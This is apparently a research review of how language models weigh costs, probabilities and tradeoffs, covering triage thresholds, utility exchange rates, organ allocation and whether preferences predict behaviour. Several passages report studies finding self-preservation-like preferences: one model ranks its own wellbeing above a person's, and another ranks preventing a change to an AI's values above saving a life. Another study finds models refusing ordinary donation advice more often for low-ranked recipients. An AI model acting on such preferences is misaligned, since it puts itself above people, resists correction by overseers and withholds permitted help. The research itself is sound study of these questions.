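| Model | Baseline | True probability supplied | Own probability supplied | Costs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2 | 89.8 | 86.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 77.3 |
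| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1 | 98.8 | 94.5 | 73.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 76.7 |

At baseline, the researchers judge each decision against a probability that the model reported in another conversation, which may differ from the one it used to decide. When the prompt contains the probability, the model and the researchers use the same number. GPT-5 with high reasoning then jumped to 100 percent, which suggests that much of its apparent inconsistency came from a mismatch between the two probabilities rather than from erratic choices. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning instead fell from 98.6 to 72.0 percent on diabetes when given its own probability, as we would expect if its high baseline score reflected nearly constant choices.

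Yamin and colleagues computed the scores in the last column from the costs fitted after prompting, so the scores don't measure whether a model used the costs it was given. A model that was asked for a ratio of 8 but always applied a ratio of 2 would score 100 percent.

### From 1:100 to 100:1 in triage

The July study of emergency triage shows more clearly how closely models follow a given ratio, because each decision was yes or no. Yamin and colleagues prompted each of 18 model configurations with seven ratios for weighing missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, from 1:100 to 100:1, then inferred the ratio implied by each set of decisions.

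The GPT and DeepSeek models tracked the prompted ratios closely over most of the range when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, the recovered ratios for GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models stayed high and barely changed with the prompted ratio, so these models kept favouring referral even when the prompt defined unnecessary referrals as the far more serious error.

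Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every reasoning level, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Suppose a model is told to use a ratio of 100:1 but acts as if it were 20:1. Its threshold is then 4.8 percent instead of 1 percent, so a patient with a 3 percent chance of an emergency stays at home, contrary to the hospital's stated policy.

Most models that don't reason fail to compare their own probability estimate with a threshold, even when the prompt states it. Yamin and colleagues tested prompts that gave a threshold instead of a cost ratio, for example by telling the model to recommend admission if the probability was at least 0.09. The results were similar to those with cost ratios. Models that reasoned generally followed the threshold, while most of the others kept to thresholds in a narrow, low range even when the prompt asked for 91 percent.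 Converting a cost ratio into a threshold is therefore not the main obstacle for these models.

When Smolin and Wilder gave models thresholds between 5 and 33 percent, the more capable models again followed them more closely. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B.

Steering worked better in triage than in the May study of diagnosis. The triage models were newer and had no option to defer. They were also told to minimize expected cost, while the diagnosis models were only asked to consider the losses. Nobody has tested how much each difference matters.

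### Doing the arithmetic and using it

Earlier experiments suggest that models can often do the necessary arithmetic but don't apply it in the middle of another task. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice exam questions and told them the points for a right answer and a wrong one, with zero for refusing. In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so refusing could never do worse than answering. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6 to 42 percent of the time. When offered a pure gamble with the same payoffs, they refused 93 to 99 percent of the time.

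Wu and colleagues then split the task into three prompts, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, the separate prompts raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question. Despite this large improvement, the model still scored below the zero it would have earned by refusing every question. Listing the same three steps in one prompt hardly helped. Two models trained to reason also needed the separate prompts, which raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

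These models are old now, but Wang and colleagues found a similar insensitivity to penalties in 2026. Counting refusals can also mislead, because a model that refuses more often after reading a warning may be responding to the warning's tone rather than its numbers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), an instruction to abstain changed the number of refusals more than the size of the penalty did.

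More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty L for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and refusing an answerable question loses 2, so a model should answer such a question when its confidence is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L). When L is 10, that threshold is 73 percent, but it would be 91 percent if refusing carried no penalty.

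In Lei and colleagues' comparison of four models, reasoning made every model more accurate on answerable questions but also led it to answer more of the questions it should have refused. For MiMo V2.5, accuracy rose from 60 to 74 percent, correct refusals fell from 82 to 58 percent, and the utility score dropped from 0.75 to 0.69. GPT-5.6 Luna's utility score rose by 0.03. Half of the questions should be refused because they lack information or rest on a false premise, so the score partly reflects how well a model recognizes such questions. Still, the results suggest that the benefit of reasoning in triage depended on a prompt that stated the costs and included an instruction to use them.

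### Beliefs that move with the stakes

If a model refers more patients after reading that missed emergencies are very serious, the recovered ratio can't show whether the model lowered its threshold for referral, as it should, or raised its estimate of the probability of an emergency. In their October study of training, Yamin and colleagues separated the two by asking the model for that probability a second time, alongside its decision.

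The test cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam, with ten records from each rewritten as short prose descriptions. Each model first estimated the probability of the event five times without seeing any costs, and the average served as its reference belief. Then, in a new conversation, the model saw the same description with a decision to make and reported both a probability and an action.

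*Belief distortion* is the average distance between the reference belief and the probability reported with the decision. *Decision error* is the share of actions that contradict the probability reported in the same response.

One of the cases is the student from the first section, for whom needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout 1,000, giving a threshold of 9.1 percent. Suppose a model puts his chance of dropping out at 70 percent before it sees the costs. If it then reports 50 percent and withholds support, its belief has moved by 20 points. The decision is also an error, because at 50 percent the expected cost is 50 for support and 500 for withholding it. If the model instead reports 5 percent and withholds support, the expected costs are 95 and 50, so the decision follows from the reported belief, but that belief has moved by 65 points. Scoring only the final answer would not distinguish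 these two failures, because the model withholds support in both.

Some movement is just randomness in the model's answers. Yamin and colleagues estimated how large the average distance would be with no real distortion:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

Here σ_C is the spread of repeated reports in response to the decision prompt, and σ_A is the spread of repeated reports in response to the belief question. The σ_A term is divided by 5 because the reference averages five of those reports. If both spreads are 0.1, the floor is about 0.09. They then removed the floor by subtracting squares, so a raw distance of 0.20 would leave an excess distortion of √(0.20² − 0.09²), or 0.18.

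Every case appeared with five pairs of costs, whose thresholds ran from 9.1 to 90.9 percent, and in eight framings. For the student's threshold, one framing offers insurance at a premium of 100 against a loss of 1,100. Another offers a bet that risks 100 to win 1,000, and a third offers a choice between a flat fee of 100 and a payment of 1,100 only if the event happens. All three break even at a probability of 1 in 11. The other five framings describe an intervention, a traded contract, an asset sale, the relative sizes of two losses, and the relative sizes of two rewards. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 decision prompts for each way of prompting a model.

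The models were three small versions of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Yamin and colleagues chose small models because some organizations must keep data on their own machines or can't afford a call to a large model for every decision.

When the prompt asked for only the probability and action, between a quarter and a half of every model's decisions contradicted its stated belief. Flipping a coin would contradict it half the time. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. The costs also shifted the models' beliefs, by an excess of 0.16 to 0.24.

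This format is demanding because the models cannot write out their reasoning. When they could reason step by step, the error fell to 5 to 8 percent for Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models, while the smaller models still erred on 15 to 50 percent of items. Written reasoning did not reliably stabilize the models' beliefs, which still moved by 0.10 to 0.27.

### Training a model on its own beliefs

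Rewarding a model for good outcomes may not teach it to use the costs it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites work in which a model was trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold stated in the prompt, but its decisions remained insensitive to that threshold. Yamin and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate complete answers.

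For each training case, the target answer contains the model's own reference belief and the action that minimizes expected cost under that belief, regardless of the true outcome. If the reference belief for the student is 70 percent, the target is "70 percent, intervene" at a threshold of 9.1 percent and "70 percent, hold" at a threshold of 90.9 percent. The researchers trained one version of each model on these short answers and another on answers that also included reasoning and the cost calculation.

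They excluded five domains, including wildfires and heart disease, from every training run. They also trained each version eight times, leaving out two framings each time. In some runs, the two framings came from the same family, such as the bet and the traded contract, so the model had seen nothing like them. In other runs, a framing similar to each stayed in the training data.

Training on short answers reduced decision errors for every model in every comparison. The improvement carried over almost completely to new domains, where five models had error rates within 3 percentage points of their rates in familiar domains and the sixth had a lower rate than in familiar domains. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since the rule for combining a probability with two costs is the same for wildfires as for loans. New framings were harder. When training left out a whole family of framings,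 16 to 43 percent of decisions still contradicted the stated belief, and a model at the upper end of that range can hardly have learned a general rule.

Training on written reasoning worked better. After it, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models made errors on fewer than 2 percent of items in familiar framings. But on unfamiliar families of framings, Gemma E4B and the same two Qwen models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason. They seem to have learned to carry out calculations they recognized but become somewhat less able to work out new ones.

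Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. After training on short answers, excess distortion fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. New framings raised it by at most 0.02, while new domains doubled or tripled it. To keep beliefs steady, a team adapting a small model would therefore need training examples from its own subject. To get the decisions right, it would also need examples in the wording its users are likely to use.

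This kind of training can make a model's decisions consistent with a mistaken belief. If the model's reference belief is that the student has a 5 percent chance of dropping out, the target answer is to withhold support, and the training reinforces that answer even if the true chance is much higher. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that they measure coherence, not accuracy. When the costs are already available as numbers, a programmer can avoid decision errors without training by applying the threshold formula to the model's reported probability. The training is most useful when the costs are described in ordinary language.

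### Noticing that a cost is missing

People who ask for advice often leave out one of the costs, and the threshold formula can't be applied without both. To test whether models notice, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half the cases, replacing each removed sentence with one of similar length about an administrative detail. The model had to report a probability, identify any missing cost, and make a decision only if it had both costs.

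In the student's case, the prompt still gives the cost of missing a dropout as 1,000, but it replaces the cost of needless support with the fact that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The correct response is to report the probability, point out that the cost of needless support is missing, and make no decision. The threshold would be 9.1 percent if needless support cost 100, but 90 percent if it cost 9,000.

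This standard is stricter than common sense. A model that estimates a 70 percent chance of dropping out should offer support unless it costs more than 2,333, over twice the harm of a missed dropout. A human adviser could safely assume it costs less, and might even take "45 minutes" as a hint that the cost is low. The strict rule makes more sense when the probability is close to a plausible threshold, or when different users would assume very different values for the missing cost.

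Before training, models that gave only short answers identified the situation correctly in 11 to 43 percent of cases, whereas always claiming to have enough information would have been right in half. Reasoning and a worked example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87 percent. After training on short answers, the smallest Gemma model reached 85 percent and every other model reached at least 93 percent. Training on written reasoning never gave better results than training on short answers and often gave worse ones.

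The trained models were less good at the decisions themselves. When a case gave both costs, the models trained on short answers still contradicted their own beliefs 12 to 27 percent of the time. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two trained copies of each model. One copy checks whether any cost is missing and, if so, stops and names it. Otherwise it passes the case to the other copy, which has learned only to decide complete cases by written reasoning. For five of the six models, the pair gave the best overall results, handling 88 to 99 percent of cases correctly from start to finish. For the smallest Gemma, it came within two percentage points of the best.

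Every prompt in these tests listed the costs that might be missing and included an explicit question about whether there was enough information. A user who has forgotten to mention a cost won't ask that question, and the study did not test whether the trained models would point out a missing cost without it.

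## Measuring tradeoffs by pairwise comparisons and choice experiments

Studies of medical decisions compare a model's choice with the probability it reports for the same patient, but many tradeoffs have no such probability to ask for. A hospital manager might want to know how many extra opening hours a model would accept to shorten the average wait by a minute, and a regulator might want to know whether the model values lives in different countries equally. To study such questions, researchers describe two outcomes, ask the model to pick one, and infer weights from many picks. This method can put very different outcomes on one scale, but without a reported probability, it doesn't separate what the model believes from what it values.

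### From forced choices to exchange rates

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), the best-known study of this kind, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The prompt presented each option as an observation about the state of the world and asked the model to answer "A" or "B" to show which implied state it would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make about 125,000 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose the pairs likely to be most informative.

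They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which uses the same idea from Louis Thurstone that McFadden built on, an average appeal plus a random part. The utility of an outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Two outcomes with equal means split the choices evenly. A larger gap between the means makes the choice more one-sided, and larger variances make it less so.

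An exchange rate needs outcomes that differ in quantity, such as saving 1, 10 or 100 lives in a given country. For each country X, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of the different quantities N:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the utility of saving N lives is 0.5 × ln(N) + 1.0 in country A and 0.5 × ln(N) + 0.3 in country B. Saving one life in A has a utility of 1.0. Saving N lives in B has the same utility when 0.5 × ln(N) equals 0.7, so N is e^1.4, or about 4. The exchange rate is therefore about four lives in B for one in A.

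That rate depends as much on the slope as on the gap between the countries. If both slopes were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same gap of 0.7 would give a rate of e^2.8, or about 16 to 1. So a model that barely distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred will produce extreme exchange rates from a small difference between countries.

A model with a rate of 4 to 1 may also choose one life in A over three in B only slightly more often than the reverse. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model picks one life in A over one in B 76 percent of the time, but over three in B only 56 percent of the time. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model "would sacrifice" three people in B for one in A.

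### Coherent utilities and unequal lives

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more orderly preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A fitted utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and more capable models had more similar utilities.

The exchange rates attracted the most attention. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Its choices also appeared to place its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers describe these rates as deeply ingrained biases and note that the same model may answer that it has no such preference when asked directly.

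The orderly choices are good evidence that the models don't answer at random. But they don't show that the exchange rates are reliable, because a model can consistently rank curing a disease above owning a parrot without having a stable preference between Japan and the United States. They also don't show whether models act on such rankings in other tasks.

### A neutral option and the order of the answers

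In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries only because it had to choose. They asked it to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

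This result shows that the forced format produced the visible ranking, but it has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may have no preference and fall back on weak associations when it must pick, or it may have a preference that it suppresses when a neutral answer is available. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each country and did not estimate exchange rates, so they did not directly test a ten-to-one tradeoff. One could test it by giving a model a choice between one Japanese life and five American lives, with a neutral option. A model that values lives equally should choose the five, while a model with the published exchange rate should choose the one.

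The order of the options can also affect the answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick one option, and that averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split. They also show that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict other choices much better, which supports this interpretation.

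The better predictions justify averaging over the two orders, but they don't necessarily show that a model that answers "A" in both is indifferent between the outcomes. The model might slightly prefer one outcome but have a stronger habit of answering "A", and the average would then hide that preference. Averaging does prevent a position habit from being mistaken for a preference between outcomes.

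### The same question in a news article or a school essay

Mazeika and colleagues did test other changes to the prompt, including translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request, relabelling the options, and placing the question after pages of software code. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But such correlations are a weak check on exchange rates because they mostly reflect large differences, such as that between saving a child and receiving a small gift. In the made-up example, halving the gap between the two countries from 0.7 to 0.35 would hardly affect a correlation across hundreds of outcomes, but would halve the exchange rate from 4 to 2.

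In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead varied the task in which the question appeared. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, compared 50 outcomes either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before choosing. The researchers collected 122,500 choices per model and fitted separate utilities for each setting.

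The overall ranking of outcomes changed little between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Rankings within narrower groups of outcomes were less stable. Across the seven world regions in which a death could be averted or a year of life added, the correlation between the two most different settings averaged 0.71, and for Qwen3 it was 0.42. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

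Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in each of five settings and compared the largest result with the smallest. This overstates the typical effect of changing the task, because it uses only the two most extreme settings. Their average over pairs of settings is 1.55. The ratio of two utilities also differs from the number of lives needed for an even trade. In the made-up example, one life in A has 3.3 times the utility of one life in B, but it takes four lives in B to match it. When one of the utilities is close to zero, the ratio becomes enormous, which may be why a few pairs shifted more than a hundredfold.

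Even so, in a companion experiment on countries, changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's preferences in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing and 5 percent for changing the randomness of its output. Asking the question with no task produced results that were among the most unusual of the five conditions, so it was not a neutral baseline.

The starting point of a series of questions can matter as well. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, studied how four models weigh losses to different groups. They assumed that a model judges an outcome by the power mean of the losses s_g,

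M_p = (Σ_g w_g × s_g^p)^(1/p),

where w_g is the weight of group g. If p is 1, only the average loss matters, and as p grows, the worst-off group counts for more and more. Take two equal groups and a choice between losses of 4 and 4 or losses of 0 and 7. A model with p = 1 prefers the second option, whose average is 3.5. Any model with p above about 1.24 prefers the first. Each answer therefore rules out a range of values, and the search usually needed no more than ten questions.

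But in a disaster relief scenario, the estimates for all four models were close to p = 1 when the search began there, and tended to be much more egalitarian when it began at infinity. Becquey and colleagues suspect that models agree with the position the user seems to hold. The search method may also contribute, because each question depends on the previous answers and an early mistake can permanently exclude the correct range.

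### Waiting time against opening hours

Researchers can learn more about a tradeoff with a *choice experiment*. They describe each option with a few numbers, vary those numbers, and use logistic regression to estimate the weight of each attribute. The most careful example in health care is *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026). The question was how long an emergency department should keep a separate minor-injuries unit open. Longer opening hours shorten the average wait but require more staff time.

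An earlier simulation produced 11 possible configurations, with average waits of 85 to 100 minutes and 21 to 84 opening hours a week. Any configuration with a shorter wait also has longer hours, so every choice involves a tradeoff. The researchers told two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, to take the perspective of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. They showed each pair of configurations in both orders, in separate requests.

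The regression predicts whether the model picks the configuration with the shorter wait:

log-odds = θ_w × Δw − θ_c × Δc + γ × z.

Δw is the reduction in waiting time as a fraction of its 15-minute range, and Δc is the increase in opening hours as a fraction of their 63-hour range. The order term z is 1 if the faster configuration comes first and −1 if it comes second. The weight on waiting time is λ = θ_w/(θ_w + θ_c), so a λ of 1 means only waiting time matters.

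In one pair, one configuration has a 90-minute wait and 60 opening hours, and the other has a 94-minute wait and 48 opening hours. Δw is 4/15, or 0.27, and Δc is 12/63, or 0.19. If θ_w is 6 and θ_c is 3, the log-odds without an order effect are 1.03, and the model picks the faster configuration 74 percent of the time. With an order effect of γ = 1.5, it picks the faster configuration 93 percent of the time when that configuration comes first and 38 percent when it comes second. A researcher who used only one order could mistake this effect for a strong preference about waiting.

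Boresta and colleagues fitted the weights on 24 pairs and tested them on new answers to the other 31. They compared the average squared error of the predictions with that of a simpler rule based only on which option came first. They estimated an uncertainty range for λ by simulating 1,000 sets of answers from the fitted regression, refitting the weights to each set, and keeping the middle 95 percent of the resulting values. They also added five pairs in which one option had both a shorter wait and shorter hours.

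| Model and role | Weight on waiting, λ (95% range) | Reduction in error from using the outcomes (95% range) | Same choice in both orders | Clearly better option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, patient | 0.70 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.006 (−0.003 to 0.018) | 26% | 7 of 10 |
| 9B, physician | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.002 (−0.001 to 0.006) | 19% | 9 of 10 |
| 9B, operations | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.002 (−0.011 to 0.017) | 23% | 8 of 10 |
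| 27B, patient | 0.75 (0.71 to 1.00) | 0.075 (0.032 to 0.119) | 35% | 10 of 10 |
| 27B, physician | 0.72 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.009 (−0.030 to 0.048) | 29% | 10 of 10 |
| 27B, operations | 0.64 (0.58 to 0.80) | 0.071 (0.033 to 0.109) | 61% | 10 of 10 |

The regression predicted the 9B model's choices with 86 to 90 percent accuracy, but so did a rule that the model always picks the first option. The regression's fitted weights for this model are close to meaningless, and for two roles the range covers every possible value. The 27B model did respond to the outcomes in the roles of patient and operations manager, though it still picked the first option in 82 and 69 percent of the test answers, respectively.

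Six times, the 9B model picked an option that was worse in both respects, always when the better option came second. This reflects a habit of favoring the first option rather than indifference between equally good outcomes. The 27B model never made that mistake, and order affected its choices only when there was a real tradeoff, which fits better with the view that order effects are a sign of indifference.

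The weights are easier to judge in ordinary units. For the 27B model in the operations manager role, a λ of 0.64 means that cutting the average wait by one minute is worth about 7.5 extra opening hours a week, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 17 hours. In the patient role, the best estimate is about 12.6 hours, but the range has no upper limit because it includes a λ of 1. The patient estimate is higher, as one might expect, but the ranges overlap too much to establish that the roles differ.

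A small error in the weight can also change the decision. The operations manager's best configuration has 48 opening hours and a wait of 89.9 minutes if the weight is below 0.658, and 56 hours and a wait of 88.9 minutes if it is above. The fitted weight was 0.645, but the average of the 1,000 simulated weights was 0.662, so the two estimates lead to different schedules. The difference matters little in this case, because the two configurations are almost equally good at either weight.

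The uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow because the simulation assumes that each role has one fixed tradeoff and that the regression describes it correctly. Both models answered without reasoning first. Larger models that reason might well depend less on the order, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

### The price of a harbour view

When price is one of the attributes, the same kind of regression gives a *willingness to pay*. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), models booking for a user made 240 choices between two hotel rooms, which differed in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and other features. If a harbour view raises the log-odds of choosing a room by 0.6 and every extra HK$100 lowers them by 0.2, the view is worth HK$300.

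The larger models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave interpretable prices that were generally higher than those of real hotel guests. Describing the user as a business traveller raised the prices, and describing the user as a student lowered them. Four smaller models tended to choose the first room whatever it offered, and the regression results sometimes implied that they preferred higher prices, so Reusens and colleagues left them out.

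Boresta and colleagues required both outcome weights to be zero or more, so a nonsensical preference for longer opening hours would appear in their results as a weight of zero on opening hours and a λ of 1. They found these values for the 9B physician and operations manager. A λ of 1 can therefore mean either that a model's choices depend only on waiting or that the data contain no sensible tradeoff.

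### Who should get the kidney

Researchers can compare models with people on choices about scarce organs, because psychologists had already put the same questions to human volunteers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several of these experiments to models from five developers and Google's open Gemma 3. One experiment used pairs of patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and was either healthy apart from their kidneys or had skin cancer in remission, which makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers compared the answers of 289 people with those from 30 runs of each model.

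People and models ranked the same two kinds of patient highest and the same two lowest, but they combined the attributes differently. People generally put age before drinking, but they would give the kidney to the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. DeepSeek's models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

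Absolute priorities like these limit what a regression can estimate. If w_age, w_drink and w_cancer are the weights, the people's choices imply that w_age is larger than w_drink but smaller than w_drink + w_cancer. DeepSeek's choices imply only that w_age is larger than w_drink + w_cancer, and it could be slightly larger or a thousand times larger. To find an upper limit on w_age, researchers would need to test the model with smaller age differences, such as 50 against 52, until its choices changed.

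In another experiment, the patients differed in ways that human volunteers had disagreed about. Models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and to the hours a patient would work after the transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. People and models nearly always agreed when one patient was better in every respect, so a test made up only of such cases would have missed these differences.

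The models' individual answers varied much less than people's. In 14 simpler cases, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of the models' answers. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since the human answers come from many people and each model's answers come from one system. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would also use one system repeatedly, so its patients would all face the same tradeoff. The models also seldom chose to flip a coin. This included GPT-4o, which had declined to rank countries whenever it could, so offering a neutral option doesn't mean a model will take it in every difficult case.

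After training on 3,960 human decisions, Qwen3-14B correctly predicted 77 percent of new human choices, up from 58 percent. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well. Similarly, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) found that language models given community members' written explanations predicted their choices no better than a weighted sum did. In that sum, the community members gave the most weight (0.37) to years of life gained per donor heart.

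### What a choice takes for granted

Comparing outcomes directly lets a researcher place money, lives, waiting times and legal rights on one scale, without knowing any patient's diagnosis or trusting a reported probability. However, the resulting weights can reflect the model's factual assumptions about the options as well as its preferences.

Different combinations of belief and preference can lead to the same choice, as in Manski's example of the ultimatum game. Suppose a model values every year of life equally, wherever a person lives. If it assumes that someone saved in country A will live another 40 years and someone saved in country B another 10, it will treat one life in A as equal to four in B. This exchange rate comes from the model's estimates of life expectancy, which may be badly wrong, and not from a bias between the countries' people.

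Mazeika and colleagues don't tell the model that people in the rejected option will die, so it could treat both options as pieces of news and pick the better one. News that rescuers saved ten people from a flood also implies that there was a flood, which is more surprising in some places than in others. Their results suggest that models do use background beliefs about how likely events are. For more capable models, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the possible candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was.

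*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 to accept inconveniences such as waiting, and used logistic regression to find the price at which each model agreed. Models sometimes turned down the money even when there was no wait, and when asked why, they often called the offer suspicious. These refusals therefore may not show how much the models value money.

The kidney experiments are similarly ambiguous. A model may rank the lighter drinker first because it treats heavy drinkers as less deserving, or because it predicts that their transplants will fail sooner. When a prompt leaves out medical facts, the model has to infer more. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025), models ranked candidates for a kidney with and without information on medical viability, and removing that information changed how highly they ranked Black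 candidates.

Stating the relevant facts reduces the problem. If the description gives how long each patient is expected to live after the transplant, any weight the model still gives to drinking is more likely to be a judgment about the patient. For outcomes such as lives in different countries, researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation how many years each rescued person would probably live, and recalculate the exchange rate per year of life. In the example above, the rate would fall from 4 to 1.

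## Whether measured preferences predict behaviour in other tasks

A preference fitted to one set of choices should predict the next choice of the same kind, but most people who measure preferences hope they will also predict behaviour in other tasks. A hospital that fits a cost ratio to a model's decisions on written cases wants to know what the model will do with patients. A researcher who finds that a model ranks some lives above others wants to know whether it also works harder for the lives it ranks higher. Several studies from 2026 test links like these, though none uses clinical costs.

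### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared one set of preferences in five unnamed frontier models with several kinds of behaviour. They asked the models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients and used Elo ratings to turn the choices into a ranking. When the models ranked 36 of the recipients directly, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92. The researchers then gave the models other tasks in separate conversations.

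Donation advice closely followed the preference rankings. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.98 when a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, and 0.80 to 0.91 when the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients. However, "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question, and a model that rates one charity as more effective will probably name it both times.

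The models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times. Requests about recipients that a model ranked lower needed more attempts, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user who asks about a low-ranked organisation would therefore get more refusals without knowing why. However, controversy could produce the same pattern if models rank controversial organisations low and also avoid giving advice about them.

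The link between preferences and behaviour nearly disappeared when the models had to do a task well. In one test, they answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The largest correlation was 0.64, but that model's accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 percent between its least and most preferred recipients.

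Slama and colleagues found no reliable effect on two harder benchmarks, GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search) and Cybench (hacking challenges). They compared each model's five most preferred recipients with its five least preferred, running every task five times for each. If a model solves about half the tasks and the runs are independent, this design can reliably detect a gap of about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench, but it would miss an effect as small as the one on the reading questions. The researchers also kept written reasoning to a minimum, so the results mostly apply to quick answers.

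### Preferred outcomes as rewards

Differences in effort are easier to see in writing tasks than in answers to yes-or-no questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, or adopting various policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted held-out choices with 94 percent accuracy on average.

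The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two texts without seeing the prompts. The researchers used the same method to compare other changes to the prompt.

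| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% (48.7 to 53.6) |
| Appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% (71.8 to 81.8) |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1 to 65.7) |
| Harmful cause | No stated cause | 40.5% (35.7 to 45.3) |

The models didn't write clearly better for a preferred outcome in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but they did in 25 when the prompt appealed for effort. Texts written for a preferred outcome were no better than those from the baseline prompt, and the appeals for effort easily improved on that baseline, so the models had room to do better. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't help either. Allowing the models to reason, which Zhou and Ackerman tried only for essays, made no difference.

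This is good evidence that any average effect is small, but a model can rank outcomes consistently without those outcomes acting as incentives. The prize would improve the writing only if the model treated it as depending on the quality of the text and would otherwise write less well than it could. People limit their effort because it is tiring, and they work harder when the reward is worth it. A chatbot trained to write well for every user may not face that tradeoff. An appeal for effort can still change the text by indicating what sort of writing the user wants. In this experiment, it made the incident reports about 66 words longer and the vocabulary of the essays less common.

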